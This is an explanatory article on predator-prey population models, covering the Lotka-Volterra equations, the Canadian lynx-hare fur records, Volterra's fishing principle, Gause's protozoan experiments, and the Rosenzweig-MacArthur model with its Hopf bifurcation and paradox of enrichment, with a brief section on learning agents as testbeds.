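# Predator-prey models and their use as testbeds for learned agent behaviour

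## What a predator-prey model is

A predator-prey model is a mathematical or computer description of how two populations change over time when one eats the other. Ecologists use these models to study why animal numbers rise and fall, and fishery scientists have used them to work out how fishing affects sharks and the fish they eat. The first appeared in the 1920s, when Alfred Lotka, a chemist by training who worked in the United States, and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra separately arrived at the same pair of equations. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have built computer versions in which each animal is a small program that learns to hunt or escape.

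The textbook example comes from the forests of northern Canada, where the Canada lynx lives largely on snowshoe hares. *Lotka-Volterra Models* (Mahaffy, 2010) tabulates records for 1900 to 1920 from the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs from trappers there. The company took in 30,000 hare pelts and 4,000 lynx pelts in 1900. Hare pelts peaked at 77,400 in 1903 and lynx pelts at 59,400 a year later. Hare pelts then fell to 18,100 by 1906, while lynx pelts kept falling until 1910. A similar cycle followed, with hare pelts peaking in 1913 and lynx pelts in 1915.

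The usual explanation is a delayed feedback loop. When hares are plentiful, lynx raise more kittens. The extra lynx eat hares faster than hares breed, so hares become scarce and lynx starve. With few lynx left, the remaining hares multiply again.

Pelt counts are an imperfect measure of living animals, since a year of heavy trapping looks the same in the company's books as a year of plenty. The cycle itself is well established, and fur traders have known about it for more than 300 years, according to Krebs, Boonstra and Boutin, in *Using experimentation to understand the 10-year snowshoe hare cycle*. The predator-prey loop alone doesn't explain it, however. Krebs, Boonstra and colleagues (2001), in *What Drives the 10-year Cycle of Snowshoe Hares?*, concluded from large-scale experiments that predation and food supply produce it together. Coyotes also hunt hares, and thinner snow has helped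 them because their feet are smaller than a lynx's and they sink in deep powder. Mongabay (2025) reports that maximum snow depth at Kluane, in Canada's Yukon territory, has fallen by a third in two decades. According to *Modelling the Canada lynx and snowshoe hare*, existing models reproduce the length and size of the cycle well, but few address the maximum and minimum densities, and none includes the hare's other specialist predators.

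### Density, rates of change and equilibrium

Population density is the number of animals per unit of area, for example 40 hares per square kilometre. Modellers prefer it to a head count because a lynx's hunting success depends on how close together the hares live. A thousand hares in one valley are easier to find than a thousand spread across a province. A density can be a fraction, so one lynx in every five square kilometres is a density of 0.2 lynx per square kilometre.

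A rate of change is the speed at which a density rises or falls at a given moment. The fur table shows roughly how large such rates can be. Hare pelts rose from 27,100 in 1910 to 40,300 in 1911, from which Mahaffy calculates a growth rate of about 0.4 per hare per year. The total rise over the year was closer to half because the new hares also breed. Lynx pelts fell from 41,700 in 1905 to 19,000 in 1906, which gives a death rate of about 0.8 per lynx per year. Both estimates are probably low, since lynx were still eating some hares in 1910–11 and raising some kittens in 1905–06.

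A differential equation is a rule that gives the rate of change from the present state. A model of hares and lynx has two such rules. Hare density grows by births and shrinks by the number of hares that lynx eat. Lynx density grows by the kittens that hare meat supports and shrinks by deaths. These rules give only current rates, so a modeller makes a forecast by calculating both rates from today's densities, moving both densities forward by a very short time, and repeating from the new densities. The two rules have to run together because each rate depends on the other species' latest density.

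An equilibrium is a pair of densities at which neither population changes. Hares are born as fast as lynx eat them, and the hares eaten support just enough kittens to replace the lynx that die. Mahaffy averages the fur figures over one cycle and estimates the equilibrium at about 34,600 hare pelts and 22,100 lynx pelts a year. The populations are also in equilibrium when both are zero.

An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die away. If a mild winter adds a few hundred hares to a forest at a stable equilibrium, the densities drift back to where they were. At an unstable equilibrium, a small disturbance grows, as when a marble balanced on an upturned bowl is nudged and rolls off. A modeller who knows only where an equilibrium lies therefore can't predict whether the populations will settle there. The fur figures, for example, swing far above and below their averages and never settle.

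The growth rate of the hares and the death rate of the lynx are parameters, numbers that the modeller sets before the calculation starts and holds fixed while it runs. A small change in a parameter usually shifts the outcome a little, but occasionally it changes the kind of outcome. For example, if a forest grows less of the food that hares eat, it can hold fewer hares, and the lynx population gradually shrinks. Below a certain level of food, even as many hares as the forest can hold would not feed enough kittens to replace the lynx that die, so the lynx die out. Mathematicians call such a threshold a bifurcation. At other bifurcations, a steady balance gives way to endless cycles.

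### The fishery question

Volterra came to the subject through the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona, soon to be his son-in-law, who had compiled statistics on the fish that reached the markets of Trieste, Fiume (now Rijeka) and Venice between 1905 and 1923. According to Linguerri's *Un'inattesa corrispondenza tra matematica e biologia*, the background was a dispute over whether motor boats were depleting fish stocks. D'Ancona found that while the First World War kept much of the fleet in port, the mix of species shifted toward predators, which were worth less at market. This was unexpected, since several years with less fishing seemed likely to make the waters richer. Sharks and skates made up 12 per cent of the Fiume catch in 1914, 36 per cent in 1918 and 11 per cent in 1923.

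D'Ancona suspected that fishing itself favoured the prey, and asked whether mathematics could show it. Volterra's method, described in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species* (1928), was to put the process roughly into words and then "translate these words into mathematical language". The central step was an analogy with physics. *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* explains that Volterra borrowed from the theory of gases, treating big fish and small fish as molecules that "collide", with some chance at each collision that the big one eats the small one. Doubling the number of either kind doubles the number of collisions.

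From this Volterra derived what the 1928 article calls the law of the disturbance of the averages. Fishing that removes both species in proportion to their numbers raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. Fishing adds to the predators' death rate, so the predators need denser prey to replace their losses. It also slows the growth of the prey, so fewer predators are enough to cancel the growth that remains. When fishing stops, both effects reverse, as they did in the Adriatic after 1914.

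Volterra showed that the law holds only while fishing removes prey more slowly than they would otherwise multiply without predators. If the prey would grow at a rate of 1 per year without predators or fishing, and nets remove them at a rate of 0.9, the two species keep cycling. At 1.1, the prey decline even without predators, and both species die out.

Volterra judged that the market statistics agreed with the calculation. They are better evidence for the law about averages than for the cycles because, as Mahaffy points out, the Fiume figures show only one rise and one fall, not an oscillation. Even to support the law about averages, Mahaffy has to assume that the fish complete their cycles in less than a year, so that a year's catch reflects the average. The proportions of fish in the catch depend on which fish the crews targeted and kept, as well as on which were in the sea.

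Lotka had reached the same equations earlier, starting from chemistry. Kingsland (2015), in *Alfred J. Lotka and the origins of theoretical population ecology*, describes his ambition to found a "physical biology" that would treat organisms and their food much as a chemist treats molecules, as parts of a system that exchange matter and energy. Lotka (1920), in *Analytical Note on Certain Rhythmic Relations in Organic Systems*, modelled a plant and an animal that grazes on it. His earlier work had led him to think permanent oscillation improbable in such systems, because it seemed to require very particular relations among the constants. He wrote of his "considerable surprise" at finding that the amounts of plant and grazer would rise and fall for ever. His book *Elements of Physical Biology* followed in 1925.

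Volterra published a summary in the journal *Nature* in October 1926 without having seen Lotka's book, and Lotka immediately wrote in to claim priority. UMBC (2024), a university course page, quotes Volterra's published reply: "In this I recognize his priority". In the 1928 article, Volterra repeats the credit in a footnote but insists that the general laws, including the fishing result, were new. Historians differ on how well the two men got on. Egerton, in *History of Ecological Sciences, Part 55*, calls their correspondence "entirely cordial". Linguerri, who worked from the letters between Volterra and D'Ancona, finds that Volterra was still making caustic remarks about Lotka in the mid-1930s. Ginoux (2018), in *The Paradox of Vito Volterra's Predator-Prey Model*, credits Volterra with the first such model for a biological situation. That seems right only if "situation" means real data,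 since Lotka's plant and grazer were also biological, though hypothetical.

### Totals or individuals

Volterra's equations track only the total population of each species, and Volterra acknowledged what this leaves out. The totals vary smoothly instead of rising by one at each birth, births happen throughout the year, and all members of a species are alike, regardless of age or size. The ecologist Kenneth Watt, whom Egerton quotes, accepted all of Volterra's deductions but complained that the assumptions "are not drawn from biological reality". Ginoux answers that Volterra could have derived the law D'Ancona needed only from a simple model, and that he went on to study seasons, age groups and larger numbers of species. Both points are fair. The model's simplicity makes it possible to prove a general result in one page, that the average populations stay the same whatever the starting numbers,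 which no amount of trial and error could establish.

The equations become unrealistic when a population gets small. Lotka proved that the oscillations alone can never wipe out either species in the equations, but added that in practice a species might become so rare that some outside accident would finish it off. In the equations, a population of one hare per thousand square kilometres recovers as readily as any other, whereas a real population that small can die out by chance, for example because the last two hares are both male.

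The alternative is an agent-based model, a simulation in which each individual follows local rules. The computer keeps a list of animals, each with a position and perhaps a store of energy. At every time step each animal moves, and may eat, breed or die, depending on what is near it. The researcher gets the population totals by counting the list, not from an equation. This kind of model can show the last lynx starving, or hares surviving in one corner of the map after they have vanished from the rest.

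Researchers cannot prove much with a simulation. Each run depends partly on chance, so another run with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance events) may end differently. If the lynx die out in three of twenty runs, the researcher can estimate the risk of extinction for those settings but learns nothing certain about others. When a simulation has a dozen rules, it can also be hard to tell which rule caused which result. Many researchers therefore use both equations and simulations, and use the equations to decide which settings to simulate.

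### Animals that learn

In a basic agent-based model, the programmer writes the rules of behaviour, such as "if a hare is within three squares, move toward it". In models with learned behaviour, the programmer leaves that rule open and the animal's program learns one. Such a program is called an agent. It takes in an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a reward, which is a number the designer has attached to certain events. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

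A lynx agent might observe the squares around it and choose one of four directions, with a reward of 1 for each hare it catches. At first its policy is close to random, and it catches hares only by chance. After each catch, the learning procedure makes the moves that came before it a little more likely in similar circumstances. After many thousands of such adjustments, the lynx may chase hares or lie in wait where they tend to pass. Learning a policy by trial and error to raise the total reward is called reinforcement learning. A hare agent can learn in the same way, with a reward for each step it survives.

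Predator-prey models are of interest largely for their emergent behaviour, meaning individual or group behaviour that neither the rules nor the reward specify directly. If hare agents rewarded only for staying alive end up moving in a tight herd, the herd is emergent. It would not be emergent if the designer had added a small reward for staying close to other hares, so anyone judging a claim of emergence has to check the reward first. Lotka's oscillations are an early example of emergence, since no term in the equations specifies a cycle.

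Researchers study learned behaviour in artificial agents using testbeds, which are small, fully controlled environments for testing claims about a wider class of systems. Predator-prey models suit this purpose for several reasons. The two sides have opposed interests, so whenever the lynx improve, the hares face a harder problem and have something new to learn. The opposition is only partial, because a lynx population that catches every hare will starve, so researchers can also study agents whose short-term success ruins them later. There is also a century of mathematics to draw on, so researchers can compare the population cycles of learned lynx and hares, or the absence of cycles, with what the equations predict for animals that meet at random and never change their habits. Finally, the outcome is easy to measure, since a researcher can check in every run whether any hares were alive after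 10,000 steps.

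## The Lotka-Volterra equations and their cycles

Let x be the density of prey and y the density of predators. The equations that Lotka and Volterra each found are

dx/dt = r x − a x y

dy/dt = e a x y − m y

where dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates of change of the two densities, and r, a, e and m are fixed positive numbers. Each of the four terms rests on a simplifying assumption about the animals, as Murray, in *Models for Interacting Populations*, sets out.

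The term r x is the growth of the prey population without predators. Each prey animal adds to the population at the same rate r, however crowded the land becomes, so the prey would multiply forever. The term a x y is the number of prey eaten per unit of time, and is based on Volterra's analogy with colliding molecules. The attack rate a measures how efficiently a predator finds and kills prey. If a = 0.1, one predator eats 1 animal per unit of time when the prey density is 10, and 100 when it is 1,000, because predators in this model never get full.

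The term e a x y is the rate at which those meals produce new predators. If e = 0.5, every two prey eaten produce one new predator, with no delay for gestation or growth. The term m y is the rate at which predators die. They have no other food, so with m = 0.5 and no prey, their density halves about every 1.4 time units.

### One cycle

Factoring the equations gives dx/dt = x (r − a y) and dy/dt = y (e a x − m). Whether the prey increase therefore depends only on the number of predators, and whether the predators increase depends only on the number of prey. With r = 1, a = 0.1, e = 0.5 and m = 0.5, prey increase while there are fewer than 10 predators per square kilometre, and predators increase while there are more than 10 prey per square kilometre.

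Suppose a district starts with 10 prey and 5 predators per square kilometre. The predators are too few to hold the prey back, so the prey multiply, and the extra food lets the predators multiply too. Prey density peaks at 21.5, just as the predators reach 10. Food is still plentiful, so the predators increase to 17.6 while the prey fall back to 10. Both populations then decline, because the predators are starving but still numerous enough to eat prey faster than the prey breed. The prey reach their lowest density, 3.6, when the predators are down to 10. The prey then recover while the predators keep dying, until the densities are back at 10 and 5 and the cycle repeats. In small cycles, the predators peak a quarter of a cycle after the prey.

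In this example, the prey vary more than the predators relative to their averages. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Ecology* (2014) attributes this to the ratio m/r, which is only 0.5 here. The larger the ratio, the more the predators vary and the less the prey do.

### Equilibrium, conserved quantity and period

At an equilibrium both rates of change are zero. If both species are present, this requires r − a y = 0 and e a x − m = 0, which gives

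x* = m/(e a), y* = r/a

or 10 prey and 10 predators in the example. The prey equilibrium contains only the predators' parameters and the attack rate, and the predator equilibrium contains the prey's growth rate. If the prey breed twice as fast, the equilibrium number of predators doubles and the number of prey stays the same.

To show that the populations return exactly to their starting point, consider the quantity

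V = e a x − m ln x + a y − r ln y

where ln is the natural logarithm. As the densities change, V changes at the rate (e a − m/x) dx/dt + (a − r/y) dy/dt. Substituting the two equations turns this into (e a x − m)(r − a y) + (a y − r)(e a x − m). The two products cancel, so V never changes. *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation* (2021) derives the same conservation law and compares it to those of other oscillating systems, such as a swinging weight that loses no energy.

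The prey part of V has a single minimum, at x*, and grows without limit as the prey density approaches zero or infinity. The predator part behaves the same way around y*. On a graph of predator density against prey density, the points that share one value of V therefore form a closed loop around the equilibrium, and the populations must travel round their loop for ever. The loop also determines the peaks and troughs given above. The starting densities of 10 and 5 give V = −1.76, and setting y = 10 in the formula then gives two solutions for x, 3.6 and 21.5, which are the prey's trough and peak.

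The period of a small cycle follows from looking closely at the equilibrium. Let u be the small amount by which the prey exceed x*, and v the amount by which the predators exceed y*. Ignoring the product of u and v, which is tiny, the equations become du/dt = −(m/e) v and dv/dt = e r u. Differentiating the prey equation again gives d²u/dt² = −r m u, the equation of a weight on a spring. Its period is

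T = 2π/√(r m)

which is 2π/√0.5, or about 8.9 time units, in the example. Neither a nor e appears in the formula, so better hunters change the densities but not the rhythm of small cycles.

Murray's textbook instead gives the period as 2π√(r/m), in different letters. This can't be right, because a ratio of two rates is not a length of time, and the mistake comes from converting back from a rescaled time. It doesn't show in the example, because r = 1 there and the two formulas give the same number.

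Larger cycles take longer. A cycle starting from 10 prey and 5 predators has a period of about 9.3, and one starting from 10 prey and 1 predator has a period of about 12.2. *Applying allometric scaling to predator-prey systems* (2019) attributes this to the prey spending much of a large cycle recovering slowly from very low numbers, while the predators dwindle towards zero. No elementary formula gives the period in general, but for the case r = m, *An Exact Closed-Form Solution of the Lotka-Volterra Equations* (2023) reduces it to a single integral that depends on the size of the cycle.

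### Volterra's principle and pesticides

Volterra's fishing result concerns the average densities over a cycle. Dividing the prey equation by x gives the rate of change of ln x, which is r − a y. Over one full cycle ln x returns to its starting value, so the average of r − a y is zero and the average predator density is r/a. The same argument with the predator equation gives an average prey density of m/(e a), so the averages equal the equilibrium densities however large the cycle is.

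Now suppose that fishing boats remove both species at a rate q, in proportion to their numbers. The prey's growth rate falls to r − q and the predators' death rate rises to m + q, and the new averages are

prey: (m + q)/(e a), predators: (r − q)/a

With q = 0.2 the prey rise from 10 to 0.7/0.05 = 14 and the predators fall from 10 to 0.8/0.1 = 8. Ecologists call this Volterra's principle. The predators' share of the fish rises from 36 per cent with this much fishing to 50 per cent without it, and D'Ancona saw a change in the same direction in the wartime markets.

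A pesticide that kills both an insect pest and the insects that eat it has the same effect as fishing. If a farmer sprays steadily enough to remove both at a rate of 0.2, the average number of pests rises by 40 per cent. Even a pesticide that harmed only the pest would leave the pest's average at 10, because the predators' average would fall to 8 and they would eat fewer pests. This problem has occurred in apple orchards, where spraying kills both the mites that feed on the trees and the mites that hunt those pests, and can leave growers with more pests than before.

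The calculation assumes continual spraying. A single spraying moves the populations to a different loop but leaves the model's parameters and averages unchanged.

### Why the cycles are fragile

The size of a Lotka-Volterra cycle depends on the population densities at the start. If a storm kills half the predators in a district at equilibrium, prey density then cycles indefinitely between 3.6 and 21.5 per square kilometre. If the storm kills nine in ten, the range is 0.23 to 55. The cycles neither shrink towards the equilibrium nor grow away from it, a property mathematicians call neutral stability. Accidents repeatedly disturb real populations, so the model implies that their cycles should drift randomly in size, sometimes bringing the populations dangerously close to zero.

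The equations are also structurally unstable, meaning that almost any extra term destroys the closed loops, which exist only because V stays exactly constant. Deakin (2008), in *History of Mathematics*, compares them with the equations of a pendulum without friction, which swings forever in the same arc. With any friction, however slight, the pendulum eventually stops. Likewise, if crowding slows the growth of the prey even a little, the loops become spirals that wind in to the equilibrium. If the only change is that predators eat more slowly as they fill up, the spirals wind outward.

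Deakin reports that Volterra told critics the equations were an excellent approximation but not a complete description. This defence is fair over a short period, just as ignoring a pendulum's friction is fine for a few swings, but it fails for the model's most famous prediction, that the cycles never end. Deakin also describes a solution that the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1936. Kolmogorov replaced Volterra's specific terms with general functions, assumed that prey can't increase indefinitely, and obtained oscillations that survive small changes to the equations.

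### The fur records and Gilpin's objection

In the Canadian fur figures for 1900 to 1920, which Gesmann (2012) reproduces from a 1953 ecology textbook, lynx peak after hares in both cycles, as the model predicts. The model's period is also about right. Mahaffy's rough estimates of 0.4 for the hares' growth rate and 0.8 for the lynx's death rate give 2π/√0.32, or about 11 years, and the hare peaks are ten years apart. This agreement is partly luck, because two errors act in opposite directions. Both rates are probably too low, which makes the calculated period too long, but the formula is for small cycles and underestimates the period of swings this large.

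Two cycles are also very little evidence. *Sparsifying priors for Bayesian uncertainty quantification in model discovery* treats the Lotka-Volterra model as a good first approximation to these years but puts the noise in the figures at about 25 per cent. According to *Causal decomposition in the mutual causation system*, the standard long series joins fur records for 1844–1904 to questionnaire answers for 1905–1935, so the commonly used figures for 1900 to 1920 may combine two kinds of data.

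In 1968 the biologist Egbert Leigh tried to fit the model to the earlier decades and found the order reversed. From 1875 on, the lynx figures tended to peak before the hare figures. Leigh ended a 60-page analysis with the words "I find the whole oscillation most mysterious." Michael Gilpin made the problem famous in 1973 with a short paper called "Do hares eat lynx?" On a graph with hares on the horizontal axis and lynx on the vertical axis, the model's loops run anticlockwise, but the fur figures ran clockwise, as if the hares were the predators.

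Murray describes how Gilpin first tried to explain the reversal by supposing that hares carried a disease that killed lynx. With an epidemic added, the model matched the figures, but no such disease is known. Gilpin also suggested that trappers caused the reversal. They may have stayed away from the trap lines when animals were scarce, and concentrated on lynx, the more valuable fur, when the animals came back.

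In field counts, lynx peak about a year after hares, as the theory predicts, but in the fur records they peak about a year before. Deng (2018), in *An Inverse Problem*, argues that pelt records reflect the catch rather than the population, and that trappers who prefer lynx will produce a catch in which lynx peak first. In Deng's fits to the 1875–1903 figures, hares always peak first in models without trappers, while models with trappers reproduce the reversal.

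Deng's explanation is plausible, but the fit only weakly supports it. The preferred model has 20 parameters, and there are no data for two of its four variables, the trappers and the hares' other predators. Deng calls overfitting a "non-issue" for models built on real mechanisms, but that is hard to accept with so many free parameters.

Two other explanations for the reversed order are weaker. The first is that Leigh entered the lynx figures a year out of place. Deng shows that moving them by a year only brings the two species into step, and that matching the theory takes a shift of three years. The second, from *Could sampling make hares eat lynxes?*, is that yearly records can reverse the apparent order, just as wagon wheels in films can seem to turn backwards. This can happen, but it would require a true cycle of about one year. *Mammalian cycles* plots counts from Kluane Lake in the Yukon,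 where hares went through only three cycles between 1987 and 2012.

Even if the peaks came in the right order, lynx and hares would be a poor test of a two-species model. Lynx are one of three main predators of hares at Kluane, and hares also cycle on Anticosti Island in the Gulf of St Lawrence, which has no lynx.

### Gause's cultures

The Russian biologist G. F. Gause wanted a test without weather, trappers or other species. His 1934 book *The Struggle for Existence* describes experiments in which the prey was *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria, and the predator was *Didinium nasutum*, another single-celled animal that needs a fresh *Paramecium* about every three hours. Gause put five *Paramecium* into half a cubic centimetre of oat broth and added three *Didinium* two days later. The predators multiplied, ate all the *Paramecium*, and starved. Gause repeated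 the experiment many times, sometimes in a large vessel with many hundreds of thousands of animals, and always got the same result.

The cause was *Didinium*'s response to hunger. In the equations, predators without food stop breeding and die off, but hungry *Didinium* kept dividing into smaller and smaller animals that could still hunt. In one day without food, three of them became about seven. The number of predators therefore kept rising as the prey ran out.

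Gause then gave the prey a refuge, a layer of oat sediment that *Didinium* couldn't enter. The outcomes differed from tube to tube. After two days the predators had eaten all the prey in 4 of 30 tubes. In another set, after six days, the predators had died out in 8 of 25 tubes and left the prey to multiply. Repeated cycles appeared only when Gause added one *Paramecium* and one *Didinium* every third day to a culture without a refuge. Gause concluded that the oscillations came from these additions and not from the interaction between predator and prey.

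Gause got a different result with another species, *Paramecium bursaria*, in *Experimental Demonstration of Volterra's Periodic Oscillations in the Numbers of Animals*. He fed it yeast, and both populations rose and fell repeatedly. A second combination of *Paramecium* and yeast did the same. Gause took this as proof that Lotka-Volterra cycles occur under controlled conditions, but he had imposed part of the model himself. The yeast didn't grow by itself, so he added more each day in proportion to the cells that remained uneaten. He also removed *Paramecium* at a chosen rate. Because he set the terms r x and m y this way, the experiment tested only the feeding and breeding terms.

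Gause tested those terms fairly loosely. He estimated the constants for feeding and breeding at several points in the cycle and judged that they didn't change markedly, though one ranged from 0.04 to 0.10. The size of the cycles is a better test of the equations. In the *Paramecium bursaria* culture, the first cycle was larger than the later ones, which Gause attributed to the large starting number of *Paramecium*. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, a large first cycle would repeat at the same size forever. The shrinking suggests that something missing from the equations damped the cycles in the living cultures.

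## Saturation, enrichment and the thresholds where behaviour changes

Real predators get full and prey run short of food or space, but the Lotka-Volterra equations leave out both limits. When a model includes them, the outcome depends on how much food the habitat provides for the prey. If it provides little, the predators die out. If it provides more, the predators survive at a steady density, and if it provides more still, both populations cycle.

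### How much one predator eats

The functional response is the number of prey one predator eats per unit of time, as a function of prey density. In the Lotka-Volterra equations it is a x, which rises without limit. The entomologist C. S. Holling, in *Some Characteristics of Simple Types of Predation and Parasitism* (1959), used a game to show why the real curve must flatten. A blindfolded assistant searched a table for sandpaper discs and picked up each one found. With more discs on the table, the assistant found them faster, but each still took the same time to pick up.

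The same reasoning gives a formula, which Smith, in *The Rosenzweig-MacArthur Predator-Prey Model*, derives in a few lines. Suppose a predator eats n prey in a time T, and each one takes a handling time h to catch, eat and digest. The predator then has T − n h left for searching. While it searches, it finds a x prey per unit of time, so

n = a x (T − n h)

Collecting the terms in n and dividing by T gives the functional response

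f(x) = n/T = a x/(1 + a h x)

Ecologists call this the disc equation, or the type II functional response. With a = 0.1 and h = 0.5, a predator eats 0.67 prey per unit of time when the prey density is 10, 1 when it is 20, and 1.67 when it is 100. It can never eat more than 1/h = 2 per unit of time, because each prey takes 0.5 units of time to handle. It reaches half of that maximum at a density of 1/(a h) = 20.

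Holling described two other shapes. In type I, the number eaten rises in a straight line to a ceiling and stays there. Filter feeders respond this way, according to Summers and Kreft (2022) in *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation*. Type III is S-shaped, for example a x²/(1 + a h x²). Predators produce this curve if they barely hunt a scarce species, perhaps because they switch to other food, and hunt it heavily only once it becomes common. This eases predation on rare prey somewhat, which helps to stabilize the populations.

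The disc equation often fits laboratory data well, but the fitted values may not hold in the wild. NIMBioS's *Type II Functional Response*, a teaching page, describes an experiment by Wiedenmann and O'Neil, who offered predatory stinkbugs six densities of bean beetle larvae. The fitted handling time was 0.9 hours, which implies a maximum of 15.5 larvae in 14 hours of daylight. In the field the same species attacked about two a day, even where beetles were plentiful, so something other than handling time limited them.

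### Adding a limit to the prey

Michael Rosenzweig and Robert MacArthur published the standard model with both limits in 1963. It uses the type II response, and it slows the growth of the prey as they approach the carrying capacity K, the density at which they stop increasing even without predators:

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K) − a x y/(1 + a h x)

dy/dt = e a x y/(1 + a h x) − m y

When the prey population is at half the carrying capacity, K, each animal contributes half as much growth as it would in an otherwise empty habitat. Ecologists represent enrichment, such as fertiliser running into a lake and feeding its algae, by raising K.

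The predators are in balance when births equal deaths, which means e a x = m (1 + a h x). Solving for x gives the equilibrium prey density:

x* = m/(a (e − m h))

In the running example this is 0.5/(0.1 × 0.25) = 20, twice the Lotka-Volterra figure of 10. At this density the predators spend half their time handling prey, so they need twice as many prey to feed themselves. The formula holds only if e is greater than m h, because otherwise even predators that eat without pause can't replace their dead.

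The prey's equilibrium density x* does not depend on the carrying capacity, so enriching the habitat raises only the equilibrium density of the predators.

### The isocline graph

A graph of predator density against prey density shows what happens as K rises. An isocline is a curve along which one species' rate of change is zero. The predator isocline is a vertical line at x* = 20, with predators declining to its left and increasing to its right. Setting dx/dt to zero and dividing by x gives the prey isocline:

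y = (r/a)(1 − x/K)(1 + a h x)

Prey increase below this curve and decrease above it. The curve is a hump that peaks at x = (K − 1/(a h))/2 and falls to zero at x = K. On the falling side, crowding slows prey growth, so fewer predators are needed to stop it. On the rising side, each predator spends so much time handling the prey it has caught that a denser prey population can withstand more predators.

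At K = 15 the hump ends to the left of the predators' line, so the two never cross. The predators need 20 prey per square kilometre to maintain their numbers, but the habitat can support only 15. At that density each predator eats 0.86 prey per unit of time, enough for 0.43 births against 0.5 deaths, so the predators slowly die out and the prey settle at 15.

At K = 20 the end of the hump touches the line. Below that value the stable outcome is prey alone. Above it the curves cross, the two species can live together, and a few predators introduced among the prey will multiply. This threshold is a transcritical bifurcation, where two equilibria meet and exchange stability.

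At K = 40 the curves cross at 20 prey and 10 predators, on the falling side of the hump, which peaks at x = 10. If a few extra prey arrive, crowding and predation push their number back down. At K = 100 the curves cross at 20 prey and 16 predators, but the peak has moved to x = 40, so the crossing lies on the rising side. If a few extra prey arrive here, the larger prey population can withstand more predators than are present, so it keeps growing and moves further from the crossing. The behaviour changes at K = 60, where the peak is at x = 20 and coincides with the crossing.

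### The Jacobian matrix

The Jacobian matrix makes this argument exact. It is a table of four numbers that describe how each species' rate of change responds to a small increase in each density. Let H(x) be the height of the hump at prey density x. The prey equation is then dx/dt = f(x)(H(x) − y), and at the equilibrium H(x*) = y* and f(x*) = m/e. If p is the slope of the hump at x*, and f′ is the slope of the functional response there, the matrix is:

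| | One more prey | One more predator |
|---|---|---|
| Change in dx/dt | p m/e | −m/e |
| Change in dy/dt | e f′ y* | 0 |

Small disturbances grow or shrink like exp(λt), where λ, an eigenvalue of the matrix, satisfies

λ² − (p m/e) λ + m f′ y* = 0

The last term is always positive, so the real part of λ has the same sign as p. The equilibrium is stable if the hump slopes downward at x*, which means x* lies to the right of the peak. Substituting the position of the peak gives the condition for stability:

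K < 2x* + 1/(a h)

In the example the threshold is 40 + 20 = 60, as on the graph. At K = 40, λ is −0.125 ± 0.33i, where i is the square root of −1. Because the real part is negative, a disturbance shrinks, halving about every 5.5 time units. The imaginary part makes the populations overshoot and swing back as the disturbance fades. At K = 100, λ is 0.1 ± 0.44i and a disturbance doubles about every seven time units. Between K = 20 and about K = 29, λ is real and negative, so the populations approach balance without spiralling. University of Amsterdam's *Hopf bifurcation in a predator-prey model* shows the same sequence of smooth approach, damped swings and lasting cycles with different parameter values.

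The equilibrium loses stability at K = 60 through a Hopf bifurcation. Above that value, disturbances can't grow forever, because the prey population has an upper limit and the predators depend on the prey. Smith then uses the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, which states that in a model with two variables, a path that stays within bounds and never approaches an equilibrium must approach a closed loop. Smith credits K. Cheng with proving in 1981 that there is only one such loop, so every pair of starting densities, other than the equilibrium itself, leads to the same cycle.

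This is a limit cycle, so unlike a Lotka-Volterra cycle, it returns to its old size after a disturbance. The threshold formula shows that such cycles need both limits. If handling takes no time, 1/(a h) is infinite and no amount of enrichment causes cycles.

### The paradox of enrichment

The cycle is tiny just above the threshold and grows quickly with K. At K = 100 the prey rise to nearly 90 per square kilometre and fall below 1, while the predators range between about 1.5 and 36. One cycle takes a little over 20 time units, and for more than a quarter of that time there are fewer than 5 prey per square kilometre. The populations never settle at the equilibrium of 20 prey and 16 predators, although it looks healthier than the one at K = 40.

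In *Paradox of enrichment* (1971), Rosenzweig examined six plausible models of one species exploiting another and found that enrichment tended to destroy the steady state in all of them. He warned that enriching an ecosystem to increase its food yield might decimate the species people wanted more of. Roy and Chattopadhyay point out in *The stability of ecosystems* that ecologists have since used the word "paradox" in several senses. Some mean the surprising result itself, and others mean the conflict between that result and the many enriched habitats that don't collapse.

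As in the Lotka-Volterra model, cycles in these equations never wipe out a species, but real populations can die out in the troughs. In a reserve of ten square kilometres, a density of 0.7 animals per square kilometre means only seven animals. *Estimates of size of cycle in a predator-prey system II* (2023) proves that when cycles in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model are large, both species stay very scarce for a long part of each cycle. It adds that real predators may survive these periods by eating something else.

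Random births and deaths can end a predator-prey cycle in two ways. If the predators die out first, the prey survive and grow to their carrying capacity. If the prey die out first, the predators then starve. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (2016) reviews a method for calculating how likely each outcome is.

Chance may also matter before the Hopf threshold. *Deterministic continutation of stochastic metastable equilibria via Lyapunov equations and ellipsoids* (2011) argues that if the carrying capacity rises slowly, random fluctuations will drive a species extinct before regular cycles appear. That is plausible for a few dozen lynx in a small reserve, but it can't be a general rule, because regular cycles do appear in laboratory vessels holding many thousands of predators.

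### Rotifers and algae

The best tests of these thresholds use a chemostat, a vessel where fresh nutrient solution flows in at a steady rate and the same volume flows out, carrying some of the organisms with it. In *Crossing the Hopf Bifurcation in a Live Predator-Prey System*, Fussmann, Ellner and colleagues (2000) grew the green alga *Chlorella vulgaris* and its predator, the microscopic rotifer *Brachionus calyciflorus*, in 380-millilitre glass chemostats. Temperature and light stayed constant, and nitrogen limited algal growth.

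The team could enrich the system by raising either the concentration of nitrogen in the inflow or the dilution rate, the fraction of the volume replaced each day. Their model had type II responses for both the algae and the rotifers, and predicted extinction, steady coexistence or cycles, depending on these two settings. The team counted a species as extinct in the model if it fell below one individual per vessel.

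Faster dilution brings more food for the algae, which favours cycles, but it also washes out rotifers, which works like a higher death rate. The second effect can outweigh the first. In the running example at K = 100, raising the death rate m from 0.5 to 0.7 moves x* from 20 to about 47 and the Hopf threshold from 60 to about 113, so the cycles stop. The chemostat model similarly predicted a steady state at low dilution, cycles at intermediate dilution and a steady state again at high dilution.

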